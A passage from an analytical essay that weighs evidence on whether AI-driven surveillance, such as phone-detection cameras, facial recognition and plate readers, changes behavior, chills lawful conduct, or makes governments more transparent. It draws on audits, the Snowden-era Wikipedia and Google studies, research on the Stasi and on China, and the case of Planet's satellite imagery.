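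In South Australia, much of the drop in drivers caught using their phones came before anyone was fined. The state's Premier reported that cameras at first caught about 1,300 drivers a day, then about 350 a day during three months in which police sent only warning letters, and fewer than 200 a day after six months of fines. The drivers knew that fines were coming, so this is still deterrence, but it suggests that publicity accounts for much of the effect. The figures come from five busy locations, where regular commuters could learn to put their phones down.

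In Queensland, the cameras produced 100,375 fines between 1 November 2021 and 25 May 2022, as CarExpert reported, or about 490 a day. In 2024 they produced 114,000, or about 310 a day. Fines are a poor measure of behavior without the number of vehicles checked, but the direction of change is the same as in New South Wales.

It is unclear whether phone-detection cameras have prevented crashes. Before New South Wales began issuing fines, officials cited a forecast that the cameras could prevent about 100 serious crashes over five years (carsales, 2019). The state's road toll was rising when the NRMA, a motoring organization, reviewed the camera figures. Monash's estimates for Queensland cover all traffic cameras and do not separate out the ones that detect phones.

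The most thorough independent examination comes from Victoria, which in July 2023 began fining drivers caught on camera using phones or not wearing seat belts. *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, 2026) concluded that nobody knows how much the program contributes to road safety. The state had no earlier data on crashes involving phones or unworn seat belts to compare with later crashes. Road deaths from all causes rose from 266 in 2022–23 to 295 in 2024–25, though the auditors note that an overall rise does not show that the cameras had no effect.

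Victoria's figures on behavior are weaker than those from New South Wales. The share of road users breaking the phone and seat-belt rules fell by about a third in two years, from 0.69% to 0.47%. The government had expected it to halve every year, which would have brought it to 0.17%. The share of people who admitted in surveys to using a phone while driving was 52% in both 2022, before the cameras, and 2024. Slightly more drivers admitted to improper seat-belt use. An outside evaluation found the cameras effective at catching large numbers of offenders, but less effective at changing an individual offender's behavior than a court appearance or a fine from a police officer.

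Some drivers may be hiding their phones instead of putting them away. *The effect of cellphone position on driving and gaze behaviour* cites research in which about 80% of drivers reported holding their phones out of sight to avoid the police. A driver looking at his lap sees less of the road than one holding the phone at the wheel, so weak enforcement could make the roads more dangerous even as recorded phone use falls. Cameras mounted above the road should help, because they can photograph some drivers' laps.

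### Why the roads suit deterrence

Traffic enforcement meets nearly all the conditions of deterrence theory. The rule is clear, since a driver is either holding a phone or not. The license plate identifies the car, so the police do not have to find the offender. A fine follows without a trial unless the driver asks for one. In New South Wales, the penalty for a seat-belt offense is a $423 fine and three demerit points, according to the NSW Government's *Buckle up*, and drivers who accumulate enough points lose their licenses.

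The chance of being caught is also high, at least for habitual offenders. New South Wales aimed to check each registered vehicle at least 20 times a year. If a driver holds a phone for a tenth of his time on the road and the cameras never miss an offense, the chance that at least one of 20 checks catches him is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A driver who sends a single text in a year would almost certainly not be caught.

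Innocent drivers are also fairly unlikely to be fined, because people check the software's work. In Queensland, an employee of the camera contractor looks at every photograph the AI flags, and then two government employees decide whether to issue a fine. A driver who disagrees can go to court. Protecting innocent people from punishment is as important as catching the guilty, as the earlier example of the builder's rubble showed.

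Few of these conditions hold for a fight outside a bar. The people involved are often drunk or angry, and software would have to tell an assault from horseplay and identify people without the help of a licence plate. The police then have to find them and prove the case. It is not surprising that cameras have reduced drivers' phone use much more than they have reduced violence.

### Facial recognition in London

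Live facial recognition, which compares passing faces with a watchlist, could let street cameras identify people much as road cameras identify cars by their license plates. London's Metropolitan Police credits it with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 (*Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, 2025). The force normally runs the cameras from vans, but between October 2025 and March 2026 it used cameras fixed to lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of the high street in Croydon, in south London.

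The Metropolitan Police reported 173 arrests during a live facial recognition pilot, and 10.5% less crime in the area than in the same months a year earlier (*Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*). It also reported a 21% fall in violence against women and girls. The force had announced a 12% reduction in overall crime after the first three months (HSToday's *12% Crime Reduction Following New Live Facial Recognition Pilot in UK*).

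The arrests are real achievements. Those arrested included a man wanted over a rape in Croydon in November and a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years. But the claim about crime comes from the organization that ran the pilot, which compared crime before and after without a comparison area. If crime fell by 8% in similar parts of London, the cameras did not cause most of the improvement.

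The cameras' short running time also makes a large deterrent effect hard to believe. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests would take about 100 hours, or only about 2% of the six months. Those hours were spread over 24 operations, each with officers on the street. The cameras could still have reduced crime at other hours by taking active offenders off the streets, or because local people did not know when the cameras were on. Extra officers might have done the same without any software.

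Catching wanted people is valuable even if it doesn't change how anyone else behaves, but it is not the benefit Ellison and Diamandis promised. A camera system that helped police solve every murder in a city might still prevent none of them if the murderers did not think ahead. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice describes a study that found no preventive effect from CCTV on any type of offending but suggested that it could be important in detecting violent crime.

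### License-plate readers

Plate readers show the same gap between solving and preventing crime, and there is less independent evidence about them. In a randomized trial published by Cynthia Lum and colleagues in 2011, police in two neighboring Virginia jurisdictions took plate readers to some crime hot spots and not to others. Crime was no lower in the places with the readers. The police had only a few readers, mounted on patrol cars, so the result may not apply to the dense networks of fixed cameras that many American towns have installed since.

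Flock Safety, the supplier whose cameras Oracle offers to connect, has claimed that its technology helps solve about 10% of reported crime in the United States. Even if the company's figure is right, it doesn't measure whether the cameras prevent crime. Independent researchers could test that by comparing towns that installed the cameras early with similar towns that installed them later. The records these networks keep can be misused, which is one reason some cities have canceled their contracts.

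### Is the record "unimpeachable"?

Australian auditors have published unusually good evidence of how often surveillance software makes mistakes, because they counted the outcomes of its alerts at each stage of human review.

| Stage | Queensland, 2024 | Victoria, per 1,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Checks by the AI | 208.4 million | 1,000 |
| Alerts from the AI | 2.7 million | 147 |
| Cases that reviewers passed to the authorities | 137,000 | 7 |
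| Fines | 114,000 | 6 |

In both states, only about 4% of the AI's alerts led to a fine. If Victoria had fined everyone the software flagged, the drivers of about 14% of all passing vehicles would have received an undeserved or unprovable fine. That would be more than four million fines for the 31 million vehicles its cameras photographed. One picture in the Victorian audit shows a wallet that could pass for a phone.

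The software is better than this suggests, because it is meant to discard photographs that clearly show nothing wrong, and a cautious operator will set it to flag anything doubtful. In Queensland it spared people from looking at almost 99% of the material. But human reviewers also make mistakes. Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that about one in six cases that passed both the AI and the contractor's staff still did not result in a fine.

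Camera systems can also apply the wrong penalty when the photograph is correct. GovTech Review's *Fault uncovered in camera detection program* (2023) reported that for almost two years Queensland's system wrongly gave drivers double demerit points for some passengers' seat-belt offenses, and that a small number of drivers lost their licenses as a result.

Even accurate face recognition software can produce mostly false alarms when few of the people it scans are wanted. Suppose cameras scan a million faces in a city and 100 of them belong to wanted people. The software recognizes 90 of the 100 and mistakes one innocent person in 1,000 for somebody on the list. It raises 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about one alert in twelve is correct.

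London's system appears to do far better than this. The Metropolitan Police reported one false alert among more than 470,000 people who passed the Croydon cameras. At that rate, the imaginary city would have about two false alerts and 90 correct ones. However, the figure comes from the police and does not include the wanted people the system missed. The police also drew up a new watchlist for each operation. A much longer list would give the software more chances to wrongly match each passer-by.

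Older and less careful uses of the technology have done serious harm. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, who is Black, for a theft he did not commit, after software matched a poor image from a shop's camera to his driver's license photo. That August, police in Aurora, Colorado, held a woman and four children at gunpoint after a plate reader flagged their car because its plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle from another state. The software had read the plate correctly, but the officers did not check what kind of vehicle they were looking for.

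Ellison's word might suit video that nobody has tampered with, but it does not suit the alerts that people would act on in his system. The Australian programs work tolerably well because their designers assumed that most of the software's alarms would be wrong, and because reviewers can take as long as they need to check a photograph. A police chief who has to stop a beating does not have time for three people to review the alert first.

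### Ring's prediction

Ring's Jamie Siminoff has forecast that AI could bring crime in normal neighborhoods close to zero within 12 to 24 months, which goes well beyond anything these studies found. He told The Verge in October 2025 that it might happen within a year, though he conceded that some crimes are impossible to stop. Pixel Envy's *The Verge Delivers a Bad Article About Amazon’s Ring* quotes the exchange, including The Verge's remark that research suggests video doorbells do little to prevent crime.

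Siminoff's 12 to 24 months end between October 2026 and October 2027. He did not define a normal neighborhood or say how close to zero he meant, so almost any outcome could be presented as a success. A fair test would require naming the neighborhoods in advance, comparing them with similar ones that have fewer cameras, and counting burglaries and assaults from police records or resident surveys instead of Ring's own data.

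Past results make success very unlikely. Cameras in residential areas were associated with 12% less crime on average. At that rate, a neighborhood with 100 crimes a year would still have 88, and even a reduction as large as the one in car parks would leave 63. The fall of about 90% in New South Wales took six years and involved a single offense that is clearly visible on camera. The offenders were in cars with license plates, and the state fined those it caught. A doorbell camera records a stranger's face for a few seconds and cannot issue fines. AI might identify more burglars, but the police would still have to find and charge them.

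Ring has since retreated from the forecast. After the press obtained an internal email in which Siminoff made a similar claim, the company said in February 2026 that he had been describing broad, long-term potential and that no single feature was designed to "zero out crime", according to Android Authority. The next month, Gioino and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Ring CEO Jamie Siminoff believes if people had more cameras* that he thought more home cameras might already have "solved" the Nancy Guthrie case. That claim is more plausible than his forecast, but it concerns investigating a crime that cameras had failed to prevent.

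## Studies of lawful behavior that surveillance discourages

Nearly everyone would welcome fewer speeding fines. But if surveillance also has a chilling effect, discouraging lawful acts such as attending a demonstration or looking up how a dirty bomb works, some of the "best behavior" Ellison promised would be a loss.

Deterrence theory predicts this effect. In the earlier formula, q is the chance that an innocent person is penalized. Suppose a reader thinks q is 1 in 100,000 for reading an encyclopedia article, and the penalty is an investigation that would cost him $200,000 in legal fees and lost work. His expected cost is $2. Reading one article is worth perhaps a dollar to most people, so he reads something else. A government can therefore discourage lawful reading even if it almost never investigates innocent people, as long as people fear that it might.

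### Schneier and Penney's argument

In July 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney made this case against Ellison in The Guardian. Schneier republished the essay on his blog, Schneier on Security, as *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026). The essay quotes Ellison's sentence about citizens but omits its date and his sentence about police. It adds, "The chilling effects are the point." Ellison's remarks do not show that he wanted people to give up lawful conduct, but the argument does not depend on his motives. The argument has four steps.

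1. People who think they are being watched conform. They censor what they say and do, and more so when the rules are uncertain, the watcher has authority, or the surveillance seems aimed at them personally.
2. AI removes the practical limits on watching. The FBI of the 1950s tracked alleged communists with wiretaps, informants and paper index cards. Software can interpret everyone's messages and movements, and could fine a person for littering on the spot.
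3. Moral reform needs people who break the rules of their day. Same-sex relationships and marijuana use were once both illegal and widely considered immoral. Many people came to accept them while they were still illegal, and the law changed last. In the meantime, a counterculture had to experiment and show everyone else that morality could change.
4. If surveillance stops the experiments, "social progress becomes impossible".

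They illustrate such a system with the case of Lao Duan, a Chinese man who lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognized him at an intersection, and an electronic billboard displayed his face, name and citizen number with a message that he was untrustworthy.

The first step resembles Foucault's self-policing, and researchers have tested it. The third and fourth are claims about history, and "impossible" is too strong because reform can also spread from places that change their laws early. California's voters legalized medical marijuana in 1996, and other states could see what happened. But that campaign grew partly out of an illegal club that supplied AIDS patients in San Francisco, as Schneier and Penney would expect.

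The US civil-rights movement needed both publicity and secrecy. Some law-breaking works because people see it, and the black students who sat down at whites-only lunch counters in 1960 wanted the country to watch. But in 1958 the Supreme Court had stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, the main civil-rights organization, because members whose names became known had lost jobs and faced threats.

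Strict enforcement might speed up reform. President Ulysses Grant said in 1869 that he knew of no better way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly. If cameras caught every jaywalker, most voters would soon be fined, and jaywalking might soon become legal. Strict enforcement would have done little to help gay men in the 1950s, because most voters had no reason to fear arrest under anti-gay laws.

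The best reply to Schneier and Penney is that surveillance can also protect people who live differently. Neighbors and mobs enforce conformity too, and the Ku Klux Klan wore hoods so that nobody could identify its members. A gay couple who expect a beating if they hold hands in the street may be freer with a camera on the corner, provided the police will act on the footage. In the 1950s, American police were raiding gay bars, so better cameras would probably have led to more arrests of gay men than of their attackers. The street-camera studies found no clear effect on violence, so this protection is possible but unproven.

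Schneier and Penney want bans on facial recognition and limits on how long anyone can keep personal data. Others doubt that governments can do without the monitoring. The Wall Street Journal columnist Holman Jenkins, whom Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 6/26/2026*, expects AI to identify and interrupt "antisocial projects" in advance. He thinks the task is to keep such surveillance within democratic and constitutional limits.

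James Ball, who worked on The Guardian's reporting of Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, offers some evidence against the first step. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026), he writes that the world "largely shrugged" at the leaks, and that life in London goes on much as before despite its cameras. He does not find this reassuring. He thinks people were safe mainly because nobody could look at all the data, and that AI now can. But researchers have measured whether people really shrugged.

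### Wikipedia after Snowden

On 6 June 2013, The Guardian and The Washington Post began publishing documents that Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence for the US government. The documents described a program called PRISM that gathered data from nine large internet companies. The surveillance had been going on for years, but the public now knew about it, so researchers could treat the disclosure as a natural experiment and compare what people read before and after.

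*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs, suicide attacks and eco-terrorism. The subjects came from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The articles had 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

Average monthly views fell 19%, from 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterward. This comparison doesn't account for any trend already under way, so Penney fitted one straight line to the 17 months through May 2013 and another to the 15 months starting in June, and measured the gap between them.

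| Wikipedia articles | Estimated drop in June 2013 | Trend afterward |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | 34% | Rising slowly |
| The same without the article on Hamas | 24% | Falling |
| The 30 that raised most privacy concern | 26% | Falling |
| All of English Wikipedia | About 15% | Rising |

Penney removed the Hamas article because wars in Gaza had raised its monthly views from a typical 72,000 or so to 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014. The last row matters most for the size of the effect, because views of Wikipedia as a whole also dropped in June, and few of those readers can have been worried about the NSA. Subtracting that general drop leaves about 10 percentage points that the disclosures might explain. Penney also looked at 25 articles about domestic security agencies, which should attract similar readers without alarming them, and found little change.

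*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, praised the diligence of Penney's study but noted that it counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift would also have affected the articles on security agencies, so it does not easily explain why views of the terrorism articles fell more. But it weakens Penney's contrast between the long decline in views of terrorism articles and the growth of Wikipedia as a whole, because his total for the whole site covers all platforms. Part of that decline may reflect readers switching to phones.

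### Did the fall begin in June?

The study became evidence in a lawsuit that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, brought against the NSA. The US Justice Department hired the statistician Alan Salzberg, at $560 an hour, to examine the study, and Penney responded as Wikimedia's expert. Both had a stake in the dispute, but their exchange is the most detailed examination of any study of this kind.

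Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, mainly objects that the method assumes a break in June 2013 and then finds one. When he moved the break to April or May, the result was also statistically significant. He suggests that the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 caused a burst of interest in terrorism that was fading by June. Views of the article on jihad more than doubled around the time of the bombing.

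An invented example shows how this could mislead. Suppose an article gets 100 views every month except April 2013, when a bombing raises it to 150. Because the spike comes near the end of the first 17 months, it tilts the first line upward, and that line predicts about 111 views for June. The actual 100 then looks like a sudden drop of almost 10%, as large as the effect left after subtracting the drop in Wikipedia as a whole.

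Salzberg also points out that readership falls in summer, and that six of the 15 months after the disclosures were summer months, compared with three of the 17 before. The keyword list dated from 2011, so it included Al Qaeda but not Islamic State, and readers may have moved on to newer subjects. He rejects the comparison articles as well, because their readership did not follow the same trend before June as readership of the terrorism articles.

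His simplest argument does not rule out a chilling effect. He concludes that the disclosures could not have caused the decline because 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013, two in May and 11 later. But a single news event can determine an article's busiest month, and a chilling effect could still lower its readership later. If the busiest months had fallen at random, 25 or 26 of the articles would have peaked before June, but 37 did. This suggests that interest was higher in the earlier period, though it does not show why.

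In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019), Penney says that Salzberg drew attention to the wrong articles. Salzberg had plotted the four most-read, on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, which few people would be afraid to read. Penney plotted the four that people had rated most sensitive, on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate. Views of each rose until June 2013, then dropped and kept falling. Ammonium nitrate still showed this pattern when he replaced its April spike of 138,000 views with the average of the months on either side, about 49,000.

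This is a good answer to the complaint about averages, but the four articles are about explosives, so a bombing would affect them most. Removing one month's spike from one of them does not remove all the interest that the Boston bombing created.

Salzberg also collected later figures and found that by 2015 average readership was often back to its earlier peaks. Much of that recovery could have come from adding phone readers, because his later figures cover all platforms while the original ones covered desktops only. The recovery is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that any effect was temporary, and neither man's data can show how long the effect lasted.

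Some readers probably avoided these articles, since views of the most sensitive ones fell while views of the ones on security agencies hardly changed. The 24% and 34% figures almost certainly overstate how many readers did so.

### Google searches

Alex Marthews, who ran a privacy advocacy group, and the MIT economist Catherine Tucker had studied the same event earlier using Google searches. Tucker had expected to find nothing. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), a later version of their paper, covers 282 search terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners, week by week through 2013. The terms came from the Homeland Security list, a list of embarrassing subjects that volunteers drew up, and Google's most popular searches of the year.

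The government's list includes words like "agriculture", which hardly anyone would hesitate to type. So Marthews and Tucker asked nearly 6,000 people to rate one term each on measures that included how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the government or with a friend. If fear of the government was the cause, searches should fall most for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the government. Comparing terms this way cancels out changes that affected all searches equally, so the design is stronger than counting one group of pages before and after.

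Searches for the terms most likely to get someone in trouble with the government fell by roughly 10% across the 11 countries. In an earlier version, the fall in the United States was about 5%, according to Tucker's summary in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. Outside the United States, people also searched less for personal subjects such as "eating disorder", which are of no obvious interest to an intelligence agency.

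One report of the findings claimed that Americans "have stopped searching on forbidden words". In *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), the statistics blog StatsChat called this a wild exaggeration of a small but definite change.

Google publishes an index of each term's popularity relative to all searches, not the number of searches, so outsiders cannot calculate how many disappeared. Some people may also have made the same searches elsewhere. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, grew quickly after the disclosures but still had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013. Switching to DuckDuckGo could explain the fall only if the people who switched had been making a very large share of the sensitive searches.

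The effect may not have lasted. Penney describes a similar study of Microsoft's Bing search engine, in which people changed their behavior immediately after the disclosures but the changes "faded quickly". The Bing study ended in January 2014, and Marthews and Tucker's main data ended a month earlier.

The two sets of data have different weaknesses, but both moved in the same direction, by roughly 5 to 10%. People were reacting to news about a distant agency that had shown no interest in them. Surveillance that identifies people by name and fines them could discourage much more lawful behavior, or people could get used to it, as Londoners have got used to cameras. Schneier and Penney assume it would discourage more, but their essay cites no measurement of how AI surveillance affects lawful conduct.

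### What people say they avoid

Surveys tend to give larger numbers. In late 2013, the writers' organization PEN American Center found that 28% of members who responded had cut back on or avoided some online activities for fear of surveillance. Writers who were worried about surveillance were probably more likely to respond. The Pew Research Center reported in 2015 that 25% of Americans who knew about the surveillance programs had changed how they used phones, email or other technology.

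In 2014, Pew found that 86% of Americans were willing to discuss the NSA story in person, while 42% of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about it on those sites. (A footnote in Penney's study wrongly gives 86% as the share who were less willing to discuss it online.) Pew also found that people were more willing to speak up if they thought their audience agreed with them. Silence online may therefore have had more to do with friends and followers than with the government, as the reputation account would predict.

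Penney warns that people tend to exaggerate their concern for privacy when asked about it, but his own study contains an exception. He asked 415 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to avoid each terrorism subject if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average was 2.62. He treats this as a sign that people would avoid the subjects, but it is below the scale's midpoint of 3, so on average they leaned toward reading them anyway. A minority who were sure they would stay away could still cause a drop in traffic.

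The surveys closest to AI surveillance concern schools and police cameras. Many American schools use software that scans what students type on school devices and accounts. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, 58% of high-school students agreed that, because of online monitoring, they did not share their true thoughts or ideas, and 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for. The schools may have wanted some of that caution, but a student who will not search for information about depression is worse off.

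The London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the city's mayor, surveyed Londoners about live facial recognition in 2019. Among people aged 16 to 24, 38% said they would stay away from events where the police were using it, but no one checked whether they later did.

Experiments with real choices do not always find a chilling effect. In a 2013 experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert, which Penney cites, the prospect of having embarrassing behavior published online did little to make participants conform. The researchers cautioned that participants had partly chosen their own exposure, and people who accept publicity may be those with the least to hide.

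### Public support for the cameras

Only a minority of people would avoid a monitored event, and majorities often approve of the monitoring. In the same London survey, 57% considered police use of live facial recognition acceptable, and support was much higher for finding people suspected of serious crimes. By 2025, in surveys for the mayor's policing office, more than four in five Londoners favored using it to find serious and violent offenders and people wanted by the courts.

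Americans have been more divided. In a Pew survey published in 2022, 46% said widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society, 27% said it would be bad, and the rest were unsure. But 57% expected crime to stay about the same, which suggests that many supporters wanted the technology for reasons other than the better behavior Ellison and Diamandis promise, such as solving crimes faster.

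Approval also depends on what people have recently learned. In July 2013, 50% of Americans approved of the NSA's programs and 44% disapproved. By January 2014, after months of further disclosures, 53% disapproved.

If most people support cameras, governments are not imposing them on an unwilling public. But majority support does not resolve Schneier and Penney's concern, which is about people the majority disapproves of. In 1960, for example, most Americans would probably have supported using cameras to enforce the laws against homosexuality.

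### Informers in East Germany

The studies of Snowden's disclosures cover a year or two at most. The best evidence on how surveillance affects a society over decades comes from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, recruited ordinary people to inform on colleagues, neighbors and friends. Even so, the Stasi kept files on only a little more than a third of the population, according to *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017).

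In 2021 the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch published a study of whether places in East Germany with more Stasi informers did worse after Germany reunified in 1990. Simply comparing places would not answer that, because the Stasi may have recruited more heavily in places that were already restless, distrustful or economically important.

Lichter and his colleagues compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of district borders. Each district had its own Stasi office, and some offices recruited many more informers than others. Two neighboring counties could therefore have similar people and industries but different numbers of informers, for reasons that had little to do with the counties themselves. If people in the county with more informers were later less trusting, the informers are a plausible cause.

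The study found that people in counties with more Stasi informers trusted each other and public institutions less, and that the difference persisted long after the Stasi had gone. They also had lower incomes, were more exposed to unemployment and were less often self-employed. The result depends on nothing else important changing at the district borders, which is hard to guarantee because the districts were also units of ordinary government.

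It is uncertain how far this finding applies to AI. East Germans learned after 1990 that friends and relatives had betrayed them, and surveillance by camera doesn't involve that kind of betrayal. If software replaced informers, people might still trust each other while distrusting the state. But the finding is a reason not to judge surveillance only by how people behave while it lasts. The Stasi's records would have shown an orderly population, yet the harm was still visible years later.

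### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most direct evidence on AI comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of local governments' purchases from facial-recognition companies with a database of protests and other unrest compiled from news reports. They found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

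The first finding makes the second hard to establish, because protests, like crime, may fall after a jump with or without cameras. Beraja and his colleagues dealt with this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which officials do not control. They tested whether weather that usually brings people onto the streets still does so in places that have already bought a lot of facial recognition.

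Good weather increased protests less in cities with more cameras. Suppose it adds ten protests in one city but only six in a similar city with more cameras. The weather cannot explain the difference, since both cities had it. But because the cameras were not assigned at random, another difference between the cities might explain it, such as a larger or more aggressive police force in the city with more cameras. News reports are also an imperfect count of protests, since a local government that is good at watching people may also be good at keeping protests out of the news.

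The study cannot fully separate deterrence from arrests either. People may have stayed home because they expected the cameras to identify them, or the police may have used the cameras to find organizers and detain them before the next protest. Only the first is a chilling effect in the strict sense, though both would silence people who wanted to protest.

The officials who bought the cameras took fewer protests as a sign that citizens were behaving better. An evaluation based on public disorder would support that view, and preventing a peaceful march over unpaid wages would count as much as preventing a riot.

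## Case evidence on whether governments and camera operators behave better

Diamandis claims that visibility improves governments, provided that citizens and officials can watch each other. China does not meet this condition, because officials can use cameras to watch protesters but protesters cannot use them to watch officials. Testing the claim therefore requires evidence from places where people outside government can see what officials do. Researchers have studied published government records at length, but most of the evidence on satellites, police killings and camera databases consists of individual cases.

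### Published records and corruption

In *Visibility, Transparency & Trust*, Diamandis cites a 2023 review of 114 studies as finding that transparency measurably reduces corruption, especially when citizens can act on what they learn. The journal and year he gives match Schnell's *To Know Is To Act?* (2023). Schnell starts with the paradox that experts prescribe transparency as a cure for corruption in the very countries where citizens have the fewest ways to hold officials to account. She found that even there, citizens react to information about corruption, especially if it spreads widely, people care about the issue, and they expect punishment to follow. Diamandis's summary is fair, although Schnell's conclusions are more about when transparency works than about how much it achieves.

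*Is Transparency the Best Disinfectant?* (Chen and Ganapati, 2018) pooled 450 results from 56 studies to estimate the effect of transparency on corruption. More transparency went with less corruption in 349 results and with more corruption in 44, while 57 showed no significant relationship. The average effect was statistically significant but small. It was larger for published budgets and online government information than for freedom-of-information laws.

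Even the small effect is uncertain, because 83% of the results relied on surveys that asked people how corrupt they thought a government was. Only four studies used a more objective measure, and only 11% of the results came from experiments. Transparency can also make corruption look worse at first. For example, if new disclosure rules cut the bribes taken by a city's officials from 100 a year to 80 but raise the number exposed from 10 to 20, newspapers will report twice as many scandals even though there is less bribery.

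The economist Benjamin Olken avoided this problem in a randomized trial of more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, published in 2007. Engineers dug up samples of the finished roads to estimate their true cost, and Olken compared that with the spending the villages reported. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut the share of money that went missing by about eight percentage points, as deterrence theory would predict. Encouraging villagers to attend meetings about the spending had little effect on average, which counts against Diamandis's expectation that citizens will do much of the enforcing.

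He bases that expectation on the work of the political scientist Alina Mungiu-Pippidi, who he says has shown that disclosure can substitute for honest institutions where the rule of law is weak. Her *Transparency and corruption* (2022) does make this argument. Its evidence includes a field experiment in India, in which a request under the new freedom-of-information law helped poor people obtain a basic public service almost as well as a bribe did.

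Her own comparison of 129 countries is less encouraging. She checked whether each government had adopted five transparency laws and agreements, and whether it published 14 kinds of record online, such as budgets, court rulings and officials' financial declarations. The average country met 79% of the legal criteria but only 53% of the practical ones. Differences in what governments published accounted for about a quarter of the differences in how experts and businesspeople rated their corruption. Some of that relationship probably exists because corrupt governments have reasons to publish less.

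Mungiu-Pippidi concludes that transparency is necessary but not sufficient to control corruption. Argentina, Colombia and Peru publish a great deal and still control corruption poorly, which she attributes to politicians' power over the courts. These cases suggest that giving citizens access to records cannot replace independent judges.

Who receives the information also matters. In *Disclosure by Politicians*, Djankov, La Porta and colleagues compared disclosure rules for members of parliament in 175 countries. Corruption was lower where politicians disclosed their finances to the public, but not where they disclosed them only to parliament. This is a correlation, and richer and more democratic countries disclose more. Still, it gives some reason to doubt Ellison's design, in which a police department's footage goes to its own chief.

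Disclosure may help even under an authoritarian government. In *New Research on the Effect of Income and Asset Disclosures*, Szakonyi (2021) argues that financial disclosure laws make a difference, citing a 2015 Russian law that required candidates for local office to disclose their finances. U4's *What works in anti-corruption* reviewed 55 studies of anti-corruption measures published between 2021 and 2025. Twenty found clear benefits from the measure they tested, and 29 found benefits only under limited conditions. Three found no significant effect, and another three, including one on the publication of government contracts, found that the measure backfired.

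So Diamandis is right that openness tends to go with cleaner government, if he means a modest effect that depends on courts, a free press and a public that cares. But these studies concern officials publishing their own records, whereas filming citizens exposes people with less power to those with more. A camera outside a mayor's house can record when she comes home, but it can't show why her cousin's company won a paving contract.

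### Satellites and war

Scholars of war take seriously Diamandis's idea, borrowed from Planet's Will Marshall, that wars begin when leaders guess wrong. In an influential 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon argued that rational leaders may fight, even when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war, because each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not and has reason to bluff. He added that a settlement does little good if either side can break it later.

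Satellites can help with both problems, because they make it harder to bluff about tanks or missile silos and can reveal a broken promise. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, each used its own satellites to check on the other and promised not to interfere with the other's. The political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke later found that serious military disputes were less likely where states had reconnaissance satellites. But for decades only a few powerful countries had them, and most of those countries also had nuclear weapons, so it is hard to be sure what prevented the disputes. Those governments also kept most of the pictures secret, so the study is better evidence about governments watching each other than about the effect of publishing photographs in newspapers.

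In the best-known test of public images, satellite photographs of Russia's buildup on the Ukrainian border did not prevent the invasion. Several European governments knew about the troops but doubted that Russia would attack, because photographs of tanks cannot show whether anyone intends to use them. Russia's leaders badly underestimated how hard Ukrainians would fight, which satellites could not have shown them either.

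Marshall told Diamandis that Vladimir Putin "thought he could get away with it" and that Planet's images "put that to bed". The images made Russia's denials harder to believe, but Putin invaded anyway. This one failure does not prove that public images never prevent wars, because if they persuaded a leader to call off an attack, there might be nothing to report.

Planet's conduct in 2026 is a more serious problem for the argument. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the company delayed releasing its images of the region by 96 hours and then by 14 days, as The American Bazaar (2026) reported. On 4 April it told customers it would withhold them indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the US government had asked all satellite-imagery providers to do this. According to Ynetnews' *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely*, the restriction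 covered images taken since 9 March, and Planet expected it to last until the conflict ended.

Planet said the 14-day delay was meant to stop adversaries from using its images to attack the United States and its allies. This concern is reasonable, but it contradicts the theory that visibility makes everyone safer, because images that show a defender where troops are massing can also help an attacker choose targets.

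The restriction also made it harder for the public to check what the American military was doing. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* described Planet's images as one of the few widely available tools for verifying strikes and assessing damage. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 175 people. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) says news organizations later reported that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible. The strike came before the 9 March cutoff, but journalists would have had more trouble documenting a similar strike after that date.

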